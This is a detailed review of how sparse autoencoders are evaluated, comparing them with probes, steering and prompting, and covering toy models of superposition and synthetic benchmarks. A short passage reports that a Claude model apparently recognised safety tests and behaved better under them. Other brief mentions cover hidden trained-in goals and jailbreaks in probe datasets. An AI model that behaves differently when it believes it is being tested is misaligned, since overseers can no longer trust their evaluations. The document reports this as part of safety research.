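In the first three rows, the SAE's apparent advantage disappears once the plain probe can also use the whole text. In the last row, the SAE keeps a small lead.

The win rates depend on few datasets. The paper refers to 60, but its full table of results lists 46, and the three percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. The drop from 19.6% to 8.7% therefore reflects only five datasets, and a different selection would probably change the exact rates. The individual scores still show that an unequal comparison can reverse a result.

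The researchers had a similar experience. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe their results as "now substantially more negative" than those in a post they published a few months earlier.

### Harmful requests at Google DeepMind

In March 2025 Smith, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a more detailed study of a single task, using probes to detect whether a user wants help with something harmful. Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda contributed to both projects, so the two are not fully independent. The team trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other collections, some of which used unfamiliar jailbreaks (additions meant to trick a model into complying). They also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a dangerous request followed by an instruction only to count its words.

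They found that the plain linear probe was almost perfect on both familiar prompts and the new collections. They had expected it to win on familiar prompts but to hold up less well on new ones than a probe restricted to a few latents. Probes with five or more latents were almost perfect on familiar prompts but lost accuracy on the new collections. The best single latent did worse than the plain probe even on familiar prompts.

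The team suspected its SAEs were at a disadvantage because their training data contained no replies from the chatbot. Fine-tuning them on real chats improved the results but did not close the gap. Probes trained on the SAE's reconstruction also did slightly worse than probes trained on the original activations, so the reconstruction had lost some of the relevant information.

The SAEs helped the researchers prepare the data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, and the researchers realized that only the harmless collection contained questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before training the final probes, so the plain probe benefited from the SAEs too. However, the team thought it could probably have found such flaws in other ways.

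After this project and the other negative results of that winter, the team decided to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority. Smith and colleagues wrote that no single failure had led to this decision. They argued that if SAEs were a large step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks on which SAEs beat simple methods. They still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring puzzling behaviour.

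### Steering

Researchers also hoped that SAEs would make models easier to control. They can steer a model towards a concept by adding a direction to its activations while it generates text. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with other steering methods for 500 concepts in each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. The concepts came from published descriptions of SAE latents, so each already had a latent that was supposed to represent it.

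The simplest rival that works on activations is the difference in means:

w = average activation on texts with the concept − average activation on texts without it

Steering adds a multiple of w to each activation, and detection takes the dot product of w with the activation. The only training is computing two averages. For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction to include the concept, and the researchers placed that instruction before the user's request.

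A language model graded each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, followed the user's request and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades:

score = 3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/request + 1/fluency)

Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero, so a method can't score well by repeating the concept's name until the answer makes no sense. Steering strength matters a lot, so the researchers chose the strength for each concept using five requests and scored the method at that strength on five others.

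| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labelled data | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

The SAE's low detection score came mostly from choosing the wrong latent. The plain methods used 144 labelled examples per concept, while the SAE latent was chosen using only the published descriptions. When Wu and colleagues used the same examples to choose the latent, the SAE's AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. In this much fairer comparison, the SAE nearly matched the plain methods. But the test was not very demanding, since a classifier based on word counts did about as well.

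Better selection did not help with steering. The difference in means scored higher than the SAE, although on only about 59% of concepts, and prompting scored far higher than both. Detection scores were generally a poor guide to steering, since the linear probe was among the best methods at detection and among the worst at steering. Wu and colleagues also warned that the published descriptions tend to focus on individual words and miss more abstract concepts, which probably lowered the SAE's scores.

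Jørgensen and Hansen published a partial rebuttal, *Steering LLMs?*, in May 2026. They discarded the published descriptions and matched latents to tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. For example, they labeled a latent "baseball" if it was active mainly in posts with that tag. After filtering out rare tags and latents with little effect on the model's output, they kept the 50 best matches per forum and chose a steering strength for each latent. On several forums, steering with these latents scored about as high as LoRA had in *AxBench*, though lower than prompting.

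This is good evidence that poor labels had held SAEs back, but weaker evidence that SAEs match fine-tuning. Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from the earlier study, which used different concepts, and they tested SAEs only on concepts for which they had already found a well-matched latent. Their concepts also seem to have been easier, since prompting scored higher on them too. A fair test would train LoRA on the same concepts and include some for which no latent matches well.

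### Does a failed probe mean a bad SAE?

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, questioned what the probing experiments could show about SAEs. In an exchange with Nanda, he argued that even a perfect SAE, which split every activation into understandable concepts and left nothing out, might not produce probes that generalize better. The experiments tested the hypothesis that a classifier generalizes better when it depends on only a few concepts, and that could be false however good the SAE is.

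Nanda replied that harmful intent is something people need to detect, so losing to a plain probe counts against SAEs whatever the reason. He would have accepted a slightly worse result. A large gap suggested to him that the SAE had not found the right concepts, either because the model has no single concept of harmful intent or because the SAE had failed to learn it. He also stressed that he had changed his mind because of several failed applications and known defects of SAEs, such as missing features.

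Marks is right about the logic, and Smith and colleagues at DeepMind had partly accepted his point. They wrote that they were no longer sure whether even an ideal SAE should beat a plain probe on new kinds of data. The probing scores are therefore better evidence about which tool to use than about whether SAEs decompose activations correctly. But two of the more detailed findings do concern the quality of the SAEs: the information lost in reconstruction, and the "living room" latent that didn't respond to French.

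Marks proposed a test he considered fairer, in which a person reads the descriptions of the latents and removes the latents that should be irrelevant. Kantamneni and colleagues had tried a small version of this, using a language model instead of a person to rank eight latents by relevance for each of three tasks with altered test texts. Keeping only the most relevant latent improved the AUC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, but pruning failed on the third. The gains were small compared with what the probes had lost when the texts changed.

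Marks and his colleagues had used the same idea in 2024 to stop a classifier from relying on gender when it predicted people's professions. Gender and profession always went together in the training data, so no labelled examples could separate them, but a person could recognize the latents related to gender and switch them off. Later work found that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well. Marks acknowledged that this made the original result less impressive. He still thought most of the value of interpretability lies in problems of this kind, where nobody can collect data that isolate the unwanted behaviour. A commenter doubted such problems would be common if researchers put as much effort into collecting data as they put into interpretability.

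They also disagreed about how much it counts against interpretability as a whole when one of its methods loses to a simpler one. According to Marks, a probe isn't an interpretability method if researchers use it only as a classifier and don't examine its direction. If such a probe wins, the task did not require understanding the model. On this view, many of the results of early 2025 count as much against interpretability in general as against SAEs.

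### Looking for concepts nobody has named

All of these comparisons begin with a known concept. In *Position* (2025), Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are most valuable for discovering unknown concepts. An auditor might use one to find out what biases a model's decisions, or a medical researcher to find unexpected predictors of disease. Peng and colleagues attribute the negative results to tasks where the concept is already known, and point to successes in tasks where it isn't.

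SAEs have had several such successes. Researchers have used them to find latents that respond to people and places the model can recall facts about, and others that respond to those it can't. When researchers activated these latents artificially, the model made up answers about unfamiliar names or answered that it did not know familiar ones. SAEs have also helped researchers uncover a goal that others had deliberately trained into a model.

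Methods for discovery should also be compared with simpler ones, which have sometimes done well. Kantamneni and colleagues found an SAE latent that distinguished ChatGPT's text from human writing but responded mainly to punctuation. This led them to discover an unintended clue in the dataset: the machine-written texts more often ended with a full stop. They then ran an ordinary logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text, and its highest outputs also pointed to punctuation. In the search for the hidden goal, semantic search of the training data, which finds passages by meaning, was a good alternative to SAEs.

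A second case was more favourable to the SAE. In CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, one latent marked many sentences labelled grammatical as ungrammatical, including "An example of these substances be tobacco." The majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000. Logistic regression also suggested that some labels were wrong. But on the sentences whose labels the language models rejected, the latent was much more accurate than the trained probe, which had learned from the faulty labels. The two were about equally accurate over all sentences, so the latent must have done worse than the probe on the correctly labelled ones.

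A weakness of these comparisons is that the researchers tried the plain methods after an SAE had shown them what to look for, and a pattern is easier to confirm than to discover. Smith and colleagues doubted that they would have noticed the question marks using linear probes alone, unless they had read through the data. An SAE also gives researchers thousands of latents to inspect, many with published descriptions, while a probe gives them one direction for the task it was trained on.

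### What the delay cost

A Google DeepMind team spent much of 2024 trying to make SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately with a given number of active latents. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), the team considered this a significant tactical error, because nobody knew how accurate an SAE had to be to be useful. The team felt that in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* it had learned little about its main question, whether SAEs could turn any activation into something interpretable. It had learned much more from comparisons on practical tasks.

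Between April and December 2024, researchers introduced seven successors to the original SAE, many of them promoted for better reconstruction. Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on Gemma-2-2B SAEs of all eight designs. Probes on the newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant, so the work on reconstruction had brought no clear improvement in probing.

Logistic regression was already available to everyone in late 2023, but comparing SAEs with it then might not have saved all of that effort. The SAEs of the time were small, and supporters could have blamed a poor result on the SAEs' immaturity. Still, the comparison would have given the designers of the next seven SAEs a second score to improve.

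Google DeepMind also describes a later case in which researchers tried the simple method first. In 2025 Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved in its usual safety tests, apparently because the model recognized them as tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, misbehaviour rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not improve on it. The DeepMind team admitted that a year earlier it would have predicted that SAEs would make this kind of steering easier. It recommends trying prompts, probes and steering vectors before anything more complicated, an approach it calls method minimalism.

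### SAE evaluation in 2026

Simple methods remain the first choice for a concept that a researcher can name and illustrate with examples. A linear probe or a difference in means takes almost no compute to train, and for steering, prompting still does better even in Jørgensen and Hansen's test, which favours SAEs. There are exceptions, such as work cited by Google DeepMind in which SAEs seemed better for building classifiers of personal information, although they did worse when the data were only in English. In null baselines from 2025 and 2026, untrained networks and partly frozen SAEs also scored surprisingly close to trained networks and fully trained SAEs.

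The case for using SAEs for discovery is stronger but less tested. Most of the evidence is individual findings, which do not show how many a person would have made without an SAE. To measure that, one could give two groups of researchers the same model and the same number of hours, give only one group an SAE, and count the planted flaws each group finds. The search for the hidden goal came close to this design, but the researchers also had training data with obviously suspicious documents, which is why a search engine could do so well.

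## Testing a method where the answer is known

Comparing an SAE with a plain probe shows which works better on a task, but not whether the SAE's latents match the features the network uses. Researchers can check that only in toy models, which are small artificial cases where they choose the features themselves. They can use toy models both to calibrate methods and to make predictions about real networks, and they could measure whether each of a toy model's assumptions holds in a real network.

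### The toy model of superposition

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition with an input x that lists n features. Each feature is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix W compresses the list into a vector h with only m numbers, and the transpose of the same matrix tries to recover it:

h = Wx

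x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and b is a learned vector of constants. Column i of W is the direction that represents feature i. Training minimizes the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance Iᵢ and summed over the inputs:

Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Without the ReLU, the model stores the m most important features, one per dimension, and drops the rest. With the ReLU, the best solution depends on sparsity. The smallest case has two equally important features and one dimension. Let p = 1 − S be the probability that a feature is active. The model could use the dimension for one feature and always output the average for the other, for an expected loss of p/3 − p²/4. Or it could set W = (1, −1), so that h = x₁ − x₂ and the two outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). These outputs are wrong only when both features are active, and the expected loss is p²/3.

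If both features are always active, sharing the dimension gives a loss of 0.333 and ignoring one feature gives a loss of 0.083. If each is active 5% of the time, the losses are 0.0008 for sharing and 0.016 for ignoring one. The better choice switches from ignoring to sharing when p, the probability that each feature is active, falls below 4/7. Elhage and colleagues found similarly abrupt switches in the models they trained.

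To measure superposition, they used the number of dimensions per feature:

D* = m ÷ ‖W‖²

Here ‖W‖² is the sum of all squared entries of W. Each stored feature has a column of length about 1, so this sum is roughly the number of stored features. With 400 features and 30 dimensions, D* plateaued at 1, where each feature has its own dimension, and at 1/2, where features share dimensions in opposite pairs, instead of falling smoothly as the features became sparser. The values of a single-feature version of the measure also clustered at 3/4 (four features arranged as a tetrahedron in three dimensions), 2/3 (a triangle in two), 2/5 (a pentagon in two) and 3/8 (eight features in three).

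Elhage and colleagues said this geometry seemed "too elegant to be true". They expected superposition to occur in real networks but were much less certain that the shapes would.

Researchers have since used the toy model to calibrate newer methods. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) specifies that its method, which splits a network's weights into separate mechanisms, should find one component per feature, each containing that feature's column of W and zeros everywhere else.

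### Five assumptions and the first measurements

The toy model's results depend on training it to reconstruct its features, and on how many features there are, how often each is active, how much each matters, and whether they occur independently. Elhage and colleagues supported some of these choices with examples, noting for instance that most tokens do not refer to Martin Luther King. They listed as an open question whether anyone could estimate the sparsity and importance curves of real models.

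In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) made some of the measurements by treating each token in the vocabulary as a feature, whose direction is the vector the model uses at the end to compute that token's score. They examined four families of models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Every token had a non-zero vector, which they took as confirmation that language models are in strong superposition.

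In a space of 4,000 dimensions, the vectors for 50,000 tokens can't all be perpendicular to each other, so some must overlap. The number of tokens is only a lower limit on the number of features, because the middle layers also represent more abstract ones, such as a text being Python code. We can't tell from the number of tokens how many of these there are.

Liu and colleagues also found that the average squared overlap between token vectors was roughly 1/m, as their toy model predicts. But 1/m is also the null baseline, since it is exactly the average for random directions in m dimensions. When there are many more vectors than dimensions, it is also nearly the lowest average possible. The result therefore shows that the token vectors spread out in all directions instead of crowding into a cone, but not that training arranged them to reduce interference.

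Their measurement of frequency is more informative. In samples of a million tokens, token frequency followed a power law with an exponent near 1, so the tenth most common token is about a tenth as frequent as the most common one. Elhage and colleagues had mostly given all features the same sparsity, which is clearly wrong for tokens. For other features, the closest available measurement is how often SAE latents activate. Those frequencies also vary widely, but they may not match the frequencies of the features themselves, because an SAE may have split one feature into several latents or merged several features into one latent.

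The remaining difference is that language models are trained to predict the next token, while the toy model is trained to copy its input. Liu and colleagues argue mathematically that the prediction loss should also grow with the squared overlaps, as long as these are small. If so, the part of the loss that depends on width should fall as 1/m, and they measured an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04 in the four families. This measurement supports their argument only indirectly, because they cite another theory that predicts the same exponent without superposition, and wider models in these families are usually deeper too.

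### Interference in a trained transformer

Anthropic researchers have measured interference more directly, in the weights of a very small language model. They study virtual weights, which are the direct effects of one component on another through the residual stream. For example, the effect of the current token "IN" on the score of "E" as the next token is the dot product of two vectors. A vocabulary of 4,096 tokens has 16.8 million pairs of current and next tokens. If the vectors have only 256 entries, training can't set each effect separately, so some effects are by-products of others. The researchers use the term "interference weights" for virtual weights that are useless or harmful.

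In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) began with a small network trained to imitate a larger, sparse one with known weights. They knew which of the small network's weights belonged to the computation it was supposed to learn, and a weight's effect on the loss predicted this.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) then applied the same measure to a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, trained on ordinary text and code. To complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model has to predict "E" after "IN". But the largest direct weight from "IN" favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight makes the prediction worse whenever it affects the output.

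The model has about 331 million virtual weights. In a random sample, 47.6% improved predictions on average. Removing the 70% with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats (the usual unit of prediction loss), and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1 nats. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of the weights provide 90% of the total benefit and 13.6% provide 99%.

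These figures are close to the importance curve that Elhage and colleagues wanted, although they describe weights instead of features. The model is almost 3,000 times smaller than Llama-3.1-8B, and the measurement takes too much compute for large models. Many of the virtual weights involve components that the researchers extracted with a method related to the SAE, and these components may be wrong. The "utions" example avoids this problem because it involves only tokens.

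### Features that occur together

The toy model's independence assumption is false for words, since a text that mentions Christmas is more likely to mention December. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, tested what changes when the features have realistic correlations. They took 10,000 common words and recorded which of them occurred in each short stretch of Wikipedia text. These lists of ones and zeros replaced the random features in the toy model, whose output for feature i is:

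x′ᵢ = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖²xᵢ + Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ), summing over all j other than i

Here wᵢ is the direction of feature i. If features are independent, the sum is noise, and the model performs best when the overlaps wᵢ·wⱼ are small or negative. If December and Christmas often occur together, a positive overlap helps the model reconstruct one when the other is present. The trained models did place related words close together, and the twelve months formed a circle. Researchers had already found such clusters and circles in real language models, but the original toy model, whose features formed tetrahedra and pentagons, did not explain them.

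Elhage and colleagues had noticed in small experiments that correlated features move closer together when the model lacks room to keep them perpendicular. Prieto and colleagues show how strong this effect is with the correlations of real text. Words formed clear clusters by meaning with 200 dimensions and weaker ones with 800. The clear clusters returned when the researchers added weight decay, a common training setting that keeps weights small.

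This affects D*, the toy model's own measure of superposition. If the features are so strongly correlated that m directions capture all of their variation, then in the simplest solution ‖W‖² equals m, however many features share the space. D* is then 1, as it is in a model that stores one feature per dimension. A researcher relying on D* would wrongly conclude that the model had no superposition.

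Correlation also changes what weight decay does. In Liu and colleagues' toy model, with independent features, strong weight decay made the model drop features until it stored about one per dimension. In Prieto and colleagues' experiments, with correlated features, weight decay encouraged features to share directions. Predictions about how a training setting affects superposition in language models therefore depend on how correlated the models' features are. Prieto and colleagues measured correlations between words in text, but nobody has established how correlated a language model's internal features are.

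*Spectral Superposition* (2026) argues that methods that treat features as independent directions also lose information about how the features relate. Its example is a model of games that represents rock, paper, scissors, heads and tails in three dimensions. A list of five separate directions would not show that rock, paper and scissors belong to one game and heads and tails to another.

### SAEs on 3,200 known features

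Korznikov and colleagues, whose frozen SAEs came close to trained ones on real activations, also tested SAEs on synthetic data. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation vector by adding up about 20 of them, with varying strengths. In one version of the data, every direction was equally common. In the other, the most common direction appeared in about 6% of the vectors and the rarest in about one in 300,000. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time, matching the data.

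The researchers counted a feature as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

| SAE design | Recovered, equal frequencies | Recovered, varied frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

All four designs had an explained variance of about 0.71 with varied frequencies. The three weaker designs still reached about 0.67 with equal frequencies, even though the BatchTopK SAE had found only three of the 3,200 features. A researcher who looked only at explained variance would have missed this failure.

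The task is hard because of interference. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√100 = 0.1. Suppose an SAE already knows a feature's direction and reads its strength with a dot product. An active feature of strength 1 contributes 1, and the 19 other active features add noise of about:

√(19 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.44

The 3,180 inactive features receive similar noise. About 1.3% of them, or 40 features, will read above 1 by chance, so 40 inactive features can look fully active when only 20 features are active. According to Korznikov and colleagues, earlier tests usually had about two features per dimension. At that ratio, with 200 features and the same 20 active, the noise would be as large, but only about two inactive features would read above 1. SAEs in practice often have 32 or more latents per dimension, so the earlier tests were much too easy in this respect.

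TopK's success with equal frequencies shows that the directions can still be learned. The noise differs from sample to sample and averages out over many of them. TopK activates exactly 20 latents on every input, while BatchTopK activates 20 on average. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the strict limit permits fewer solutions that reconstruct well but miss the true features.

The low scores with varied frequencies have a partly different cause. Under the frequencies the researchers chose, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, and the rarer half for only about 0.7%. An SAE can therefore miss the rarer half with almost no loss in reconstruction quality. This is a serious defect for a safety researcher who hopes to find a rare but dangerous feature, though it matters less to someone who only wants to describe what a model does most of the time.

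### Does synthetic data resemble real activations?

Real activations may be easier to decompose than the synthetic data. Korznikov and colleagues matched the ratio of features to dimensions found in practice, but the noise depends on the ratio of active features to dimensions. Their synthetic data had 20 active features in 100 dimensions. In their main comparison on Gemma-2-2B, the SAEs had 160 active latents in 2,304 dimensions, which would give noise of about 0.26. Only about five of the 73,728 latents would then read above 1 by chance. Nobody knows whether the number of active latents is close to the number of active features, but if it is, the synthetic test was considerably harder than the real task.

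*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a more elaborate test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and 34 active on average. It includes correlations and a hierarchy, in which a feature such as "golden retriever" can be active only if "dog" is. The typical length of its vectors matches that of one layer of a small Pythia model. By the same calculation, the noise is about 0.21.

SAEs did much better here. The best design, Matryoshka, reached an F1 score of about 0.88, although it was among those that recovered only 7–9% of features in the other study. F1 measures how well each latent detects its closest feature, while Korznikov and colleagues measured how many of all the features had a matching latent. The SAEs in *SynthSAEBench* had 4,096 latents, enough to match at most a quarter of the features, but they could still get a perfect F1 score. SAE designs may also rank differently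 on different synthetic datasets.

Logistic regression probes scored 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so the SAEs did worse than simple probes here too. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso list several other patterns that their benchmark shares with language models. For example, the SAEs with the best reconstruction did not have the best latents. As the features overlapped more, one design, Matching Pursuit, explained more variance, but its latents matched the features less well. The researchers could discover this only because they controlled the overlap and knew the features.

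Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower bound, because an SAE that fails when features really are directions is unlikely to work on a language model. This argument holds only if the synthetic data are no harder than real activations in some other way. They acknowledge that they do not know how many features a language model has, how those features are correlated or arranged in a hierarchy, or how much superposition there is. The original toy model had to assume largely the same quantities. Better measurements of real models would therefore make these benchmarks more convincing. Until then, a researcher can vary the unknown settings and check whether the conclusion still holds. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did this for several settings, and Matryoshka SAEs generally kept their lead in latent quality.

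### Calibrating the scores

Researchers can also use known features to test the scores they use to judge SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 SAEs on the same synthetic data and checked whether the scores rose with the SAEs' true quality. As controls, he included SAEs with random weights, one with a shuffled dictionary, and a perfect one built from the true features.

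Two standard scores failed his checks. Spurious correlation removal is based on the 2024 work in which Marks and his colleagues switched off latents related to gender. It measures how much disabling such latents reduces a probe's bias. When the test disabled many latents, better SAEs tended to get worse scores. Targeted probe perturbation disables the latents that matter most to one probe and measures whether this degrades that probe more than the others. When the test disabled 500 latents on Gemma-2-2B, the score fell as the SAE trained, which would imply that training makes an SAE worse.

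The most reliable score was sparse probing on the 113 datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues had collected, but even it separated versions of the same SAE design poorly. Chanin trained four similar versions three times each, and on several other scores a different version scored best in each round. A small improvement reported from a single training run could easily be due to chance.

His synthetic features have no meaning in English, so he could not use them to test auto-interpretability or causal editing. Oikarinen and colleagues showed that neurons with a known function can provide a partial test of auto-interpretability.

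### Planted mechanisms

Some interpretability methods look for circuits, the components and connections that produce a particular behaviour. To test these methods, researchers need a network whose circuit is already known. InterpBench, a 2024 benchmark, provides small transformers into which its developers built known circuits.

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used ten of these networks to test faithfulness, the usual score for a circuit. To compute it, a researcher replaces the signals on every connection outside the circuit and measures how closely the output matches the full network's. The replacements can be signals from another prompt, averages, or zeros. Geng and colleagues made rival circuits of the same size by swapping some of the correct components for wrong ones. They checked whether the circuit that gave the network's own answers more often on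 new prompts also had the higher faithfulness score.

When signals were replaced with those from other prompts, the worse of two rival circuits got the higher faithfulness score in 0.7% to 16.3% of pairs, depending on the task. When they were replaced with zeros, the rate reached 70% on two tasks. On one of those, altered circuits outscored the planted mechanism in 72% of comparisons, although they matched the network's answers 61 percentage points less often on average. Replacing a signal with zero can put the remaining components in a situation that never occurs in normal use, and circuits that happen to work in that situation then score higher.

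The problem also affects circuits that automatic search methods find in ordinary language models. With signals from other prompts, the worse circuit had the higher faithfulness score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method. A better search algorithm would not fix this, because some of the better circuits it found would still score lower than worse ones.

Geng and colleagues judged every circuit by its answers when signals from outside the circuit were replaced with signals from other prompts. This test may favour that kind of replacement over averages and zeros, which could account for part of the difference between them. Matching the network's answers is also weaker evidence than matching its mechanism, since different circuits can give the same answers. In November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still listed shared benchmarks with known circuits as future work,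 and left open whether a mechanistic explanation has a single correct answer.

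## Drawing the whole curve instead of reporting one point

Suppose a chemist measures water samples known to contain 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 milligrams of iron per litre and gets readings of 0, 0.20, 0.40, 0.70 and 0.85. On the standard curve through these points, a reading of 0.30 from an unknown sample corresponds to about 1.5 milligrams per litre. The curve also shows where the instrument is precise. On the steep part, an error of 0.02 in the reading changes the answer by 0.1 milligrams per litre. Between 4 and 8 milligrams per litre the curve flattens, and the same error changes the answer by about 0.5.

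Researchers have often published interpretability scores without such a curve. Three of these scores are especially easy to misread: how well an SAE preserves a model's predictions, how strongly a network reacts to a disturbance, and how well steering works.

### Converting loss recovered into compute

Loss recovered compares two increases in prediction loss, one from inserting an SAE's reconstruction and one from setting the activations to zero:

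loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) ÷ (L_zero − L_original)

Suppose the original loss is 3.0 nats, the loss with the SAE is 3.4, and the loss with the activations replaced by zeros is 11.0. The SAE recovers 7.6 ÷ 8.0 = 95% of the loss. But a model guessing at random among 60,000 tokens would also have a loss of 11.0, so almost anything looks good by comparison. If a researcher replaces the activations with their average instead, and the loss is 7.0, the same SAE recovers only 3.6 ÷ 4.0 = 90%.

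Neither percentage shows how much worse the model has become. For that, one can ask how much training compute a model with the same loss would need. If loss falls as compute to the power −0.05, then:

compute ratio = (3.0 ÷ 3.4)^(1 ÷ 0.05) = (3.0 ÷ 3.4)²⁰ ≈ 0.08

The model with the SAE predicts text as well as one trained on about a twelfth of the compute. The same increase of 0.4 nats matters less in a weaker model, where going from 6.0 to 6.4 is equivalent to training on about a quarter of the compute.

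Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) made this conversion for GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. When they inserted an SAE with 16 million latents, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with 10% as much compute. They reported in a footnote that the same SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss by the usual formula.

The result depends heavily on the exponent. With −0.07 instead of −0.05, the invented example gives a sixth of the compute instead of a twelfth. Measuring the curve on a family of models is safer than borrowing an exponent. Figures in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) make this possible for Pythia. The second column below is the standard curve.

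| Model | Loss | Loss with an SAE inserted |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 4.54 | 4.72 |
| Pythia-160M | 3.95 | 4.11 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.19 | 3.30 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.97 | 3.20 |

With the SAE inserted, the largest model predicts slightly worse than the intact 1.4-billion-parameter model. EleutherAI trained both models on the same amount of text, so the SAE makes the largest model perform like one trained with about four fifths less compute. If zeroing the activations reduced the model to random guessing, its loss would be about 10.8, and loss recovered would be 97%.

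Part of this loss increase comes from the very large activations that distort explained variance. When the researchers let the direction with the most variance bypass the SAE, the increase shrank by 44% in Qwen-2.5-7B but by at most 11% in the eight other models they tested.

Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the model instead of the SAE. They inserted a finished SAE and trained small additions to the model's weights to bring its predictions closer to the original ones. On Google's Gemma models, this closed 30–55% of the gap in loss caused by inserting the SAE. The drawback is that the SAE now applies to a slightly different model from the one the researcher set out to explain.

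They also drew a curve for Llama-3.1-8B that matters to anyone tracing computations through several layers, which can require several SAEs at once.

| SAEs inserted | Loss, original model | Loss, adapted model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.60 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 3.55 | 2.45 |
| 5 | 9.88 | 2.94 |
| 7 | 7.83 | 2.78 |
| 10 | 9.89 | 3.36 |
| 15 | 11.00 | 5.78 |

Random guessing over Llama's vocabulary would give a loss of 11.8, so with 15 SAEs the original model predicts barely better than chance. Nothing in the first row suggests this. The dip at seven SAEs is probably due to the choice of layers, because the set of five includes layer 30 and the set of seven stops at layer 28.

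### How much damage a random error does

An SAE's reconstruction differs from the original activation. In March 2024 Wes Gurnee compared this error with random errors of the same length in GPT-2. He measured how much each changed the model's next-token predictions using KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The KL divergence was 2.2 to 4.5 times as large for the SAE's errors, which suggested that SAEs systematically lose something the model's predictions depend on.

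The random errors in this comparison were isotropic, meaning every direction was equally likely. Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others. Suppose 50 of 768 directions carry 90% of the variance. An isotropic error puts only 50 ÷ 768, or 6.5%, of its squared length into those 50 directions. Covariance-matched noise, which varies in the same directions as real activations and in the same proportions, puts about 90% there. A covariance-matched error therefore moves the activation √(0.90 ÷ 0.065) ≈ 3.7 times as far in those directions as an isotropic error of the same total length. If the model's output depends mostly on those directions, isotropic noise will seem harmless.

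Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated Gurnee's test with matched noise. They got each direction by taking the difference between two random vectors drawn with the mean and covariance of real activations. The damage from this noise was generally close to the damage from the SAE's errors. The two were nearly equal at layer 6, but a gap remained at some other layers. The SAE's errors were as harmful as before, but they no longer looked unusual for their size. The errors aren't random, either, since about half of the error vector can be predicted from the original activation with a linear formula, according to *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*.

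Lee and Heimersheim also found a flaw in an earlier attempt at a better baseline. Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, had pushed each activation towards another one, real or random:

direction = target − original

Moving along this direction adds some of the target but also removes some of the original activation, and the removal caused much of the damage. When Lee and Heimersheim left the original activation out of the direction, real and random targets had nearly the same effect. Heimersheim then added a note to the earlier post saying he was less confident in its result on sensitive directions.

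All these comparisons depend on the size of the disturbance. Heimersheim and Mendel rotated real activations in random directions and found that GPT-2's predictions barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees. They called this flat stretch a plateau. A researcher who tested only small rotations would conclude that none of the directions matter.

The curves for different SAEs can also cross. Lee and Heimersheim lengthened the errors of end-to-end SAEs, which are trained on the model's predictions instead of its activations. The damage stayed low up to a length of about 50, then rose steeply. For comparison, two real activations at that layer are typically about 82 apart. Sparser SAEs of this type had more harmful errors at some lengths and less harmful errors at others.

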